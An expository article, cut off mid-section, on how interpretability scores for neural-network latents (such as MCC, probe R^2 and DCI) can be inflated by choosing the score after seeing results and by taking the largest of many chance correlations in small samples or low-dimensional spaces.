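# Interpretability scores chosen after the results: chance correlations, noise and small latent spaces

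## What an interpretability score measures

Interpretability research tries to find out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent. The network turns each input into a list of internal numbers before it produces an output, and nobody assigns those numbers a meaning in advance. A researcher may suspect that one of them tracks something a person would recognise, such as the brightness of a picture or the tense of a sentence. An interpretability score measures how closely the number tracks that property. The score is often a correlation or an average of correlations, and it is often the largest one found among several candidates.

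An interpretability score can be high for reasons that have little to do with the network. The researcher may have decided what the score measures only after seeing the results. Or the score may be the largest of many noisy correlations, which can easily be large by chance when there are few examples.

### Latents and factors

A *latent* is one internal variable of a network's representation, with a number for each input. All the latents together span the *latent space*, where every input is a point with one coordinate per latent. A *factor* is a human concept or a known cause of variation in the data, with a label for each input. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the assumption that usually joins the two: a few meaningful factors, such as the positions of objects in a scene, generate the data,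 and a good representation recovers them. (Confusingly, they and many others also use "latent" for the true factors. The sense that matters here is the network's own variable.)

Synthetic images make the cleanest test because the researcher knows every factor exactly. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, rendered 200,000 images of a teapot and drew five factors at random for each: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. They gave each of four models ten latents and checked which latent varied with which factor. Researchers can also generate text with known factors. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They then looked for these four concepts inside two language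 models.

In language models, the latents often come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that researchers train to express the model's activations (its internal numbers at some layer) as a combination of a few features out of many. An encoder turns the activation vector $a$ into latent values $f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}})$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as $\hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$ (notation from *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Each latent has a value for every input and a fixed direction in activation space, given by its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

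### Correlation and cosine

Take one latent and one factor, and write down their values on $n$ examples: $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the latent and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the factor. The (Pearson) *correlation* between them is

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}},$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the two averages. It lies between −1 and 1. Interpretability scores nearly always use the absolute value $|r|$, since a latent that falls steadily as brightness rises is as informative as one that rises with it. Correlation registers only straight-line relations. If $x$ spreads evenly around zero, then $x$ and $x^2$ have a correlation of zero, although the first fixes the second completely.

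*Cosine similarity* compares two directions instead of two sets of measurements. For directions $u$ and $v$ with $D$ coordinates each,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It applies when the factor itself has a known direction in activation space, because the researcher planted it there or estimated it with a probe. According to Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the evaluation of SAEs relies mostly on correlational measures of this sort.

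The correlation is the cosine between the list of $n$ $x$ values and the list of $n$ $y$ values after each list's average is subtracted from it. When the two scores are used to assess a latent, the correlation depends on when the latent is active and the cosine depends on its direction, so the scores can differ widely. In a setting with known features, Bal found SAE latents that matched a feature's direction at a cosine of about 1.000 but never fired when the feature was present.

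### From a table of correlations to one number

With $m$ latents and $k$ factors there are $m\times k$ correlations. Locatello and colleagues note that many scores start from a table of this kind and reduce it to a single number. The scores differ mostly in how they reduce it.

The simplest way is to take, for each factor, the largest entry:

$$\text{best match}_j=\max_{1\le i\le m}|r_{ij}|.$$

This is the *best-match score*, whether the search uses correlations or cosines. It can match two factors to the same latent.

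The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) adds that restriction. Each factor gets a different latent, and the pairing is the one that makes the total as large as possible:

$$\text{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}|r_{\pi(j)\,j}|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of giving the $k$ factors $k$ different latents. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the metric to Hyvärinen and Morioka's work of 2016. The recipe in *ICE-BeeM* (2020) has three steps: compute every pairwise correlation, find the best assignment, average the correlations it selects.

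A three-by-three case is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the absolute correlations are these:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Size | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Position | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The six possible pairings, written as the latents assigned to hue, size and position in that order, have totals of 1.6 for (1, 2, 3), 1.1 for (1, 3, 2), 2.0 for (2, 1, 3), 0.9 for (2, 3, 1), 0.9 for (3, 1, 2) and 0.3 for (3, 2, 1). The largest is 2.0, so the MCC is 2.0/3, or 0.67. In that pairing, hue is assigned latent 2 instead of its best match, latent 1, because size correlates only weakly with the other latents. Averaging the best-match scores gives (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.70, but counts latent 1 twice. Assigning latents greedily, largest correlation first, pairs size with latent 2 and gives an average of only 0.53. Ten latents and five factors have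 30,240 possible pairings, so in practice an assignment algorithm is used to find the best one.

Papers use the label "MCC" for different calculations. The definition in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) assumes as many latents as factors. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) allows more latents than factors, averages over the factors only, and correlates ranks instead of raw values, so a latent that always rises with a factor gets the maximum score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fill the table with cosines between SAE directions and true feature directions. Mueller and colleagues average best-match scores without one-to-one pairing, picking each concept's latent on one set of sentences and measuring its correlation on another. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use no human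 factors. They compare the features of two separately trained SAEs and report an MCC of 0.80 for one type of SAE on language-model activations. That figure measures consistency between training runs, which could be perfect even if no person could name the features.

Still, MCC is the most important score to understand because it is widely used. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) searched recent conference papers on recovering hidden factors and found 62, of which 25 relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ and two on DCI.

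### Scores that use a predictor

The $R^2$ of a *linear probe* involves no hunt for a single matching latent. The researcher fits a weighted sum of all the latents, $\hat y_t=b+\sum_i w_i x_{ti}$, to predict the factor, and then computes

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. $R^2$ can be negative on examples the probe was not fitted to. With one latent, it equals $r^2$ on the examples used for the fit.

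$R^2$ and MCC can differ for the same network and both be correct. Let two uncorrelated factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ have equal variance, and let the network's two latents be $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. Every correlation between a factor and a latent is then $1/\sqrt2$ in absolute value, so the MCC is 0.71. But half the sum of the latents is $z_1$ and half their difference is $z_2$, so $R^2$ is 1. The latents together determine both factors, but neither latent alone determines either one. $R^2$ suits the claim "the network represents brightness", while MCC suits "this latent represents brightness". A researcher who has not chosen between these claims beforehand has some room to report whichever score is higher.

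*DCI disentanglement*, which Eastwood and Williams introduced alongside measures of completeness and informativeness, also starts from a predictor, and measures whether each latent matters for only one factor. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of latent $i$'s importance that goes to predicting factor $j$, the latent scores $D_i=1+\sum_j P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}$, which is 1 when all its importance goes to one factor and 0 when it is spread evenly. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the more important latents. It is 0 in the sum-and-difference case. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) points out the same pattern for evenly mixed representations, even though a linear probe can read them perfectly. The score also depends a good deal on the predictor. One of the teapot models scored 0.66 with a linear predictor and 0.90 with a random forest, on the same ten latents.

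An *automated interpretability score* replaces the labelled factor with a description in words. In the method that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) call simulation scoring in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a language model reads an explanation of a latent and predicts how strongly the latent will fire on each piece of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, so it depends on the explanation as well as on the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoid this dependence in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by showing the judge four texts that activate a latent and one that does not, and counting how often it identifies the one that does not. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

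### Three things called a small latent space

People say "a small latent space" and mean different things by it, and the differences matter for how far to trust a score.

A "small" latent space can mean one with few latents, so that $m$ is small. The teapot models had ten latents, whereas some of the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied have about 131,000 in each layer. With fewer latents, there are fewer candidates for the best match, so a high score is less likely to arise by chance, other things being equal.

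A small latent space may mean one with few dimensions, $D$, in which to compare directions. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note when they draw their synthetic features, the typical size of the cosine between two random directions shrinks as $1/\sqrt D$, so the directions are nearly at right angles when $D$ is large. The typical size is about 0.04 in their 768 dimensions but about 0.32 in ten dimensions, where a cosine of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable.

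A "small" latent space may also mean one with few labelled examples per latent, so that $n/m$ is small. This is not really a property of the latent space, and a very large space can be the most affected. Eastwood and Williams had ten latents and 17,854 test images, or almost 1,800 images per latent. Joshi and colleagues give the opposite case of a large language model with 4,096 internal dimensions and a few hundred labelled samples, well under one per latent.

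Having few examples is mathematically similar in some ways to having few dimensions. A correlation is the cosine between two lists of $n$ numbers after subtracting each list's average, so correlating over twenty examples is like comparing directions in a space of nineteen dimensions (subtracting the average removes one). The number of latents in the network doesn't affect this.

### Ten latents, twenty examples

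In an invented example, a network describes every image by ten latents, and a researcher has labelled twenty images for one factor, brightness. Of the correlations between each latent and the labels, the largest in absolute value is 0.50, for latent 7. So $m=10$, $n=20$ and $k=1$, there are two labelled examples per latent, and the best-match score is 0.50. With only one factor, the MCC is also 0.50. On these twenty images, a linear fit on latent 7 accounts for $0.50^2$, or a quarter, of the variance in brightness.

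Is 0.50 a lot? The customary yardstick is the *p-value*: the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no relation whatever. For a correlation, the calculation goes through

$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}=\frac{0.50\times\sqrt{18}}{\sqrt{0.75}}\approx 2.45.$$

Joshi and colleagues explain that this quantity has Student's $t$ distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom, here 18, when the latent and the factor are unrelated and normally distributed and the examples are independent. The probability of a value beyond 2.45 in either direction is then about 0.025, so about one in forty unrelated latents would score at least this well. Many fields treat a probability below 0.05 as statistically significant.

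The 0.025, however, applies to a single latent that the researcher chose before computing any correlations. Here the researcher chose latent 7 because it had the largest correlation of the ten.

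## What goes wrong when the score is defined after the results

The researcher in the example chose the score as well as the latent. A rank correlation or a probe's $R^2$ would have been about as easy to defend as the ordinary correlation. If the researcher settled on the ordinary correlation after seeing the results for the twenty images, the p-value of 0.025 would be too low even if the network had only one latent instead of ten.

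### What makes a definition post hoc

A score has a *post hoc definition* if the researcher decides what it measures, or how to compute it, after seeing the results it will be used to evaluate. The definition includes the formula and every other rule needed to turn the data into one number, such as which layer to read and which images to leave out. The results include anything that hints at the outcome, such as a scatter plot or a trial run on the same images.

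In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write the result as $T(y;\varphi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\varphi$ is the full set of choices. When the researcher fixes the definition in advance, $\varphi$ is the same whatever the data turn out to be. A post hoc definition makes $\varphi$ depend on the data, so the reported number is $T(y;\varphi(y))$.

The harm comes from letting the results influence the choice of score, and timing is only a sign of that influence. Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, borrows the idea of *use novelty* from the philosopher John Worrall: evidence can test a hypothesis, even if the evidence came first, as long as nobody used it to construct the hypothesis. Likewise, a researcher who has already seen the correlations does no harm by picking a score for reasons the correlations could not have influenced. Readers can't check this, and researchers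 often can't be sure of it themselves, so in practice people go by timing.

Defining a score after seeing the results is different from two related practices. *Post-hoc interpretability* means explaining a model after training it, as opposed to building the explanation into the model. An SAE trained on a finished language model is post-hoc in that sense, even if researchers chose its score years earlier. The other practice is testing many hypotheses with one fixed score. For example, a researcher might compute the same correlation for each of ten latents, in which case readers can count the tests.

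*Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology* (Nagy, Hergert and colleagues, 2025) defines *p-hacking* as repeatedly testing closely related hypotheses until the desired effect appears, then reporting only the analysis that worked. Switching scores can be a form of p-hacking. A researcher can also p-hack without changing the score, by labelling more images until the p-value drops below 0.05. And a researcher can define a score after seeing the results without ever computing a second one.

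HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them (Kerr, 1998). It changes the claim, whereas defining a score post hoc changes the measurement. For example, a researcher studying brightness might find that latent 7 follows contrast. Presenting contrast as the original question would be HARKing. Keeping the question about brightness but swapping one correlation for another because the second came out higher would be post hoc definition. HARKing also implies concealment, whereas a score picked from the results is post hoc even if the paper admits it, though the admission lets readers allow for it.

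### One analysis is enough

Gelman and Loken explain that a researcher who computes only one score may still have chosen it based on the data. They distinguish four cases: a single fixed test; a test chosen beforehand from several possible ones; a single test that would have been different if the data had been different; and "fishing", where the researcher runs many tests and reports the best. They think the third case is common. When critics object to it, researchers often reply sincerely that they computed only one score, because they think they are being accused of fishing.

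A p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with the other datasets that chance could have produced. Suppose an unrelated latent has a 5% chance of passing each of two scores, A and B, independently. The researcher looks at a plot and computes only the score that looks more promising. If the plot reliably shows which score the latent would pass, the latent passes whenever it would have passed either one, which happens $1-0.95^2=9.75\%$ of the time. Computing both scores and reporting the better one would give the same rate.

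Researchers can let the results shape their choice of comparison without realizing it. Gelman and Loken discuss two papers that appeared in the same psychology journal in 2013, both relating women's behaviour to the menstrual cycle. One team compared days 6–14 with all other days. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Each team found a statistically significant effect, and each could have adopted the other's definition and cited a precedent for it. Gelman and Loken accept the first team's statement that it wasn't fishing for a significant result. They object that a different comparison would have seemed just as natural if the data had looked different.

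### The choices in an interpretability study

An interpretability study offers at least as many choices. These are some that a researcher with the ten latents could defend:

| Choice | Defensible options |
|---|---|
| Score | ordinary correlation, rank correlation, probe $R^2$, DCI |
| Summary | the best latent, or the average over all latents |
| Factors | every labelled factor, or only those that vary enough in the data |
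| Layer | the last layer, the middle one, or the one where the factor is clearest |
| Threshold | a latent "represents" a factor from 0.3, from 0.5, or from 0.7 |
| Latents to drop | none, those that never fire, or those that fire on nearly everything |

Two options for each of the six rows give $2^6=64$ definitions of the score. Changing the choice in a single row can change the result a lot. The best latent in the example scores 0.50, but the average over all ten is only about 0.21 if the other nine have absolute correlations around 0.18, which is typical of unrelated latents with twenty examples.

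The choice of threshold can matter even more. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, gives the example of predicting re-posts of social media messages. A model that predicts whether a message will get at least ten re-posts can be almost 100% accurate. With the same data and the same kind of model, predicting the number of re-posts gives an $R^2$ of about 35%. Few messages reach ten re-posts, so a model can be right nearly every time without being able to tell which ones will.

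A researcher who chooses a score after seeing the results has many published metrics to choose from. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed automatic metrics for judging explanations of AI models. They found 362 publications that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the more than 400 resulting metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly target fidelity, meaning that the explanation reflects how the model really reaches its output. Few of the metrics come with a clear threshold for a good explanation, and the field has no agreed rule for when to use which. Not all 41 groups suit comparing latents with human concepts. The review considers 22 usable or adaptable for concept-based explanations, but found published uses for only six.

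Most of these metrics need not be mistakes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight ways of measuring faithfulness, a concept closely related to fidelity, and argues that the concept doesn't determine which one to use. If so, a researcher who picks the score that makes their results look best can still give good reasons for the choice.

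### From a choice of scores to a wrong error rate

Having many scores to choose from is harmless on its own. The argument that post hoc choice makes results unreliable goes like this:

1. Reasonable scores give different verdicts on the same network.
2. Noise in the data pushes these scores up and down at least partly independently.
3. A researcher who chooses after seeing the results tends to choose a favourable score.
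4. An unrelated latent therefore gets several chances to pass, and passes more often than the stated error rate.

Different scores can lead to different verdicts. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) applied five disentanglement scores to the same type of model, a standard variational autoencoder (a network that compresses images into a few latents and rebuilds them). The averages ranged from 0.035 to 0.766. This gap somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the same value may be high on one score's scale and low on another's. Comparing rankings avoids this problem. *DocXEval* (2026) ranked explanation methods by several faithfulness metrics and found that some rankings correlated at around 0.5 to 0.65, while two of the metrics showed no correlation with the others. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*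 (2026), Tomsett and colleagues had earlier found that the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another.

Switching between scores gives a latent another chance to score well only if noise affects the scores differently. It does in small samples, where one unusually bright image out of twenty can change an ordinary correlation a lot and barely affect a rank correlation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measured how well each of four automated interpretability scores agrees with itself when one part of the procedure changes, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.50 is poor. For the language model Apertus-8B, changing the text corpus gave an agreement of 0.41 on one score and 0.02 on another. No two of the four scores failed under the same conditions.

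Researchers' drift towards favourable choices is well documented, though mostly outside AI. Rubin lists six surveys in which between 27% and 58% of researchers admitted to HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) at least once. They were psychologists and management researchers, so the figures are only indirect evidence about interpretability. For machine learning, Hullman lists reporting only the most flattering metrics among the ways results become too optimistic, and thinks that most of this happens unintentionally. Respectable reasoning can also lead researchers to do this. Gelman and Loken take from Humphreys and colleagues the argument that the measure that shows an effect is probably the least noisy one. That may well be true, but it is a mistake to then draw conclusions from that measure alone.

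How much does the error rate rise? If a researcher can choose among $J$ definitions, each with a 5% chance of passing an unrelated latent, and the definitions are statistically independent, the chance that at least one passes it is

$$1-(1-0.05)^J.$$

If there is no real effect, the probability that at least one of five independent definitions gives $p<0.05$ is 22.6%. It rises to 40.1% for ten definitions and exceeds one half from fourteen onwards. In the example, if the researcher had chosen latent 7 before seeing any data but picked among five independent definitions afterwards, the probability of a result at least as striking as $p=0.025$ would be $1-0.975^5$, or about 12%.

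Real definitions overlap, so a latent that fails one is more likely to fail the other, which lowers the false positive rate. If the two definitions always agreed, the second would add no false positives. But the overlap has to be large to lower the rate much. For two definitions whose test statistics are normally distributed, the rate is 9.75% when the statistics are independent, about 9.1% when they correlate at 0.5, and about 7.0% when they correlate at 0.9.

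### What simulations found

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with two groups of 20 observations each. They drew all the observations from the same normal distribution, so any apparent effect was a false positive. They then allowed some of the choices researchers commonly have, and counted how often at least one analysis reached $p<0.05$ over 15,000 simulated samples.

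| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5) or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect depends on it | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or none | 12.6% |
| Choose the measure and add observations | 14.4% |
| Choose the measure, add observations and use gender | 30.9% |
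| All four | 60.7% |

Choosing the outcome measure is the closest equivalent to choosing a score. It involves three tests, which would have a false-positive rate of 14.3% if they were independent. Because they overlap, the rate is about a third lower. More importantly, no single choice raises the rate above 13%, but all the choices together raise it to 60.7%, about the same as 18 independent definitions would. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, the combined rate is still 21.5%. These percentages are specific to this experimental design and should not be applied to interpretability studies, where the choices and their overlaps are different.

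Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how convincing the outcome can look. Students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After the team adjusted for fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others ($p=0.040$). Everything in the short report was accurate, but it left out that the students had answered a dozen questions, there had been a third song, and the team had checked the results after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

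Simmons and colleagues reject making the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of definitions, because nobody knows that number. It would have to include analyses that the researcher never ran but would have run on other data. Correcting for the ten latents is easier, since their number is on record.

### Borderline cases

Suppose a researcher gets a disappointing result, checks the code and finds that it paired the images with the wrong labels. Correcting the code after seeing the results changes the calculation but not the definition of the score, because the intended formula determines the correction. Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Means to valuable exploration*, likewise accept departures from a plan if researchers do not choose them to get a smaller p-value. But people look harder for bugs when they dislike the result. If the researcher would have left the code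 alone after a high score, an unrelated latent has had two chances to score high, one with the wrong labels and one with the right ones, and the error rate is back at 9.75%. Checking the code equally carefully whatever the result removes the problem.

A score is post hoc only in relation to particular results. If researchers define a score after seeing the results on one dataset and then test it on a new dataset, the score is not post hoc for the new one. Activations from a different layer on the same twenty images would not count as a new dataset, because the labels are the same and the activations are probably similar.

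A score that already exists in the literature is harder to classify. Rubin discusses the parallel case for hypotheses using the old joke about a Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. If the Texan instead dusts off the wall and finds that the bullet hit a target somebody else painted years ago, the hit is informative, because the shot didn't affect where the target was. This seems right when the wall has one old target, but when it has 400, it is hard to miss them all. A researcher who searches the published metrics after seeing the results and stops at one that gives a high value has chosen the definition based on the results, even though other people wrote the formula.

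A score fixed in advance can still measure the wrong thing. If a researcher decides beforehand to measure brightness with labels that record contrast, the conclusion will be wrong even though the 5% error rate is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes errors of estimation, such as failing to correct for multiple comparisons, from measuring something other than what the claim is about. One of its examples of the second problem is treating a probe's ability to read a concept from a network as evidence that the network computes the concept. Fixing the definition early doesn't prevent this. A score invented after the results may be an excellent measure of the right thing, but it has to be tested on other data.

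### Exploration and the freedom to invent measures

Defining a score before seeing the results can seem to require that researchers already know what they are looking for, which would be a poor way to study networks that nobody understands yet. Hullman and her co-authors asked six doctoral students in machine learning to try a procedure for fixing analyses in advance. One said the procedure would hardly have fitted his earlier work on the behaviour of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, because that work was exploratory.

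The critics of post hoc analysis mostly agree with him. Gelman and Loken write that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance. Simmons and colleagues think everyone should explore, as long as they either report the work as exploration or repeat the successful analysis exactly on new data. Höfler and colleagues go further and give exploration its own goal of producing claims that are likely to survive a strict test later. Even Kerr, who suspected that HARKing does more harm than good, conceded that the question was open.

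Exploration cannot supply a p-value. A researcher might say that the paper would have been different if the data had been different, since a paper should report what turned up. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for this reply, but they point out that a researcher who makes it gives up the claim that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The 0.50 for latent 7 is then an observation about twenty images, which may be a good reason to label more.

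A late choice can distort the result less when there is more data. Rubin imagines two people who know that a coin is biased but not in which direction. One tosses it three times, gets two tails, and decides that it favours tails. The other tosses it 100 times, gets 66 heads, and decides correctly that it favours heads. Both formed their hypotheses after seeing the results, but the larger sample made an error much less likely. The teapot study's 17,854 test images similarly make late choices much safer than twenty would. An unrelated latent would exceed a correlation of about 0.015 only 5% of the time, so choosing among a few dozen correlation scores is unlikely to produce 0.50 from noise alone. A large sample does not, however, stop anyone from reporting the more flattering of two accurate numbers. For example, one teapot model got two different DCI scores from different predictors, and more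 images would not remove that difference because it comes from how the score is defined.

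## Why the largest of many chance correlations is large

Even if the score had been fixed in advance, the 0.50 would still be the largest of ten correlations. It should therefore be compared with the *chance maximum*, the largest correlation or cosine that a search finds when no candidate is related to the factor.

### What one unrelated latent scores

A latent that has nothing to do with brightness has a correlation of zero with it over all possible images, but over twenty images the correlation will land somewhere to either side of zero. Gong, Zhang and Liu (2017), in *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models*, state how far it tends to land. If the latent and the factor are independent and Gaussian (normally distributed), the squared correlation over $n$ independent examples follows a Beta distribution, one of a family of distributions on the numbers from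 0 to 1:

$$r^2\sim\text{Beta}\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{n-2}{2}\right).$$

Its average is $1/(n-1)$, so a single unrelated latent explains about 5% of the variance in twenty labels.

*Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011) gives a probability density for $r$ itself, proportional to $(1-r^2)^{(n-4)/2}$. With two examples, the correlation is always −1 or 1, because a straight line fits any two points. With three, −1 and 1 are still the most likely values. With four, every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. With five or more, the density peaks at zero, and the peak narrows as $n$ grows.

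A correlation over $n$ examples is the cosine of the angle between two directions in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) uses the fact that a list of $n$ independent Gaussian labels, once centred (by subtracting its average) and scaled to length 1, points in a uniformly random direction in that space. The size of a chance correlation therefore depends on how closely a random direction lines up with a fixed one.

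Archimedes showed that when two parallel planes cut a sphere, the area of the surface between them depends only on the distance between the planes. The height of a random point on the sphere is therefore uniform from bottom to top. On a sphere of radius 1, that height, measured from the center, is the cosine of the angle between the point's direction and the vertical. With four examples, subtracting the mean leaves three dimensions, so the correlation is uniform at $n=4$.

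With more dimensions, more of the sphere's surface lies near the equator, at right angles to the fixed direction. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angle $\theta$ between two random directions has a density proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{D-2}$. In 768 dimensions, 95% of random pairs are within about 4 degrees of a right angle, while in ten dimensions, 95% are within 37 degrees.

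Cai and Jiang also give the density of the cosine, which is proportional to $(1-r^2)^{(D-3)/2}$. This is the density of the correlation with $n-1$ replaced by $D$. Having few dimensions therefore inflates chance scores in the same way as having few examples, and any result about one applies to the other when $n-1$ is swapped with $D$.

### The best of several

With four examples, the absolute correlation of an unrelated latent is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of $m$ independent uniform numbers is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $x^m$, so its average is $m/(m+1)$. For ten unrelated latents, the largest correlation averages 0.91 and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being below 0.50.

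For other values of $n$, let $F(x)$ be the probability that one unrelated latent has an absolute correlation of at most $x$. If the latents are independent,

$$P(\text{largest}\le x)=F(x)^m.$$

The table gives the probability of a chance correlation of 0.50 or more.

| Examples | One latent | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 39% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 14% | 78% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 22% |
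| 50 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The researcher's case is the row with twenty examples. If none of the ten latents had anything to do with brightness, the best of them would still reach 0.50 in 22% of such studies, or more than one in five. (This is not the probability that latent 7 is unrelated to brightness, which also depends on how plausible a relation was to begin with.)

Choosing the best of several latents also raises the correlation needed to pass the customary 5% threshold. With twenty examples, a single latent needs a correlation of 0.44. The best of ten needs about 0.60 to keep the probability of passing by chance at or below 5%, and the observed 0.50 is well below that.

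If the researcher had labelled five factors instead of one and reported the highest of the fifty correlations, the chance of reaching 0.50 would be about 71.5%, and the threshold would be about 0.68. These two figures treat the fifty correlations as independent, which is slightly wrong even for pure noise. Cai and Jiang prove that, for independent data of this kind, any two of the correlations are independent but the whole set is not. Real factors are also often related, as brightness and contrast are, in which case fifty correlations give fewer than fifty separate chances of a high value.

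### A formula for any number of candidates

A rough argument gives the size of the chance maximum for any $m$ and $n$. One unrelated latent exceeds $x$ with a probability of very roughly $(1-x^2)^{(n-2)/2}$. Among $m$ latents, the expected number above $x$ is $m$ times that. The largest should be somewhere near the $x$ at which the expected number is one:

$$m\,(1-x^2)^{(n-2)/2}=1.$$

Solving for $x$ gives

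$$x=\sqrt{1-m^{-2/(n-2)}}$$

for correlations. For cosines in $D$ dimensions, the shift of one turns it into

$$x=\sqrt{1-m^{-2/(D-1)}}.$$

Zhang proves that these expressions are asymptotic upper bounds. As $m$ grows, the probability that the squared chance maximum exceeds the squared bound by any fixed percentage goes to zero, whatever the number of examples. For independent Gaussian latents, the ratio of the chance maximum to the bound also tends to 1, so no smaller bound would hold for every set of latents.

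Here is the bound for several searches, next to the exact median for independent candidates, which half of all chance searches exceed.

| Search | Zhang's bound | Exact median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 latents, 20 examples | 0.475 | 0.42 |
| 10 latents, 100 examples | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 512 latents, 20 examples | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 131,072 latents, 20 examples | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 131,072 latents, 300 examples | 0.28 | 0.26 |
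| 1,000 directions, 10 dimensions | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 directions, 768 dimensions | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The bound tends to be too high, most noticeably when there are few latents. The rough probability in the argument above is too large. At $x=0.475$ with twenty examples, it is 0.10, while the true value is 0.034. The largest correlation can still exceed the bound. With ten unrelated latents and twenty examples, it exceeds the bound of 0.475 in about 29% of searches. Zhang also derives a correction for finite $m$, which puts the median for this case at 0.42, in agreement with the exact value. With only a few latents, there is little reason to use the bound, since $F(x)^m$ is quick to compute.

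When $n$ is large compared with the logarithm of $m$, the bound simplifies to

$$x\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

This version is much better known in statistics. For ten latents and twenty examples it gives 0.48, which is reasonable. For 1,000 directions in ten dimensions it gives 1.18, which is impossible because a cosine can't be larger than 1. Anyone working with a small space or a small sample needs the full formula.

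The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so the number of examples can grow much more slowly than the number of candidates. Going from ten latents to 131,072, about the size of a large SAE, multiplies the candidates by 13,000, but keeping the bound at 0.475 takes only 94 examples instead of 20. If the number of examples stays fixed, the chance maximum rises slowly towards 1 as latents are added. Zhang explains this by counting the $2^n$ orthants, the counterparts in $n$ dimensions of the four quadrants of a plane. If the number of candidates grows faster than $2^n$, they cover the sphere so densely that a new random direction will be close to one of them wherever it points.

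A researcher can also search over both members of the pair, such as by looking for the two most similar directions in a set. Cai and colleagues calculate that among all 1,225 pairs of 50 random directions in 30 dimensions, the largest chance cosine can be around 0.615. Comparing one fixed direction with the other 49 would give a bound of only 0.49.

### Fewer latents, fewer dimensions

These formulas seem to conflict for small latent spaces. A network with ten latents has few candidates, which lowers the largest chance correlation, but it also has few dimensions, which raises it.

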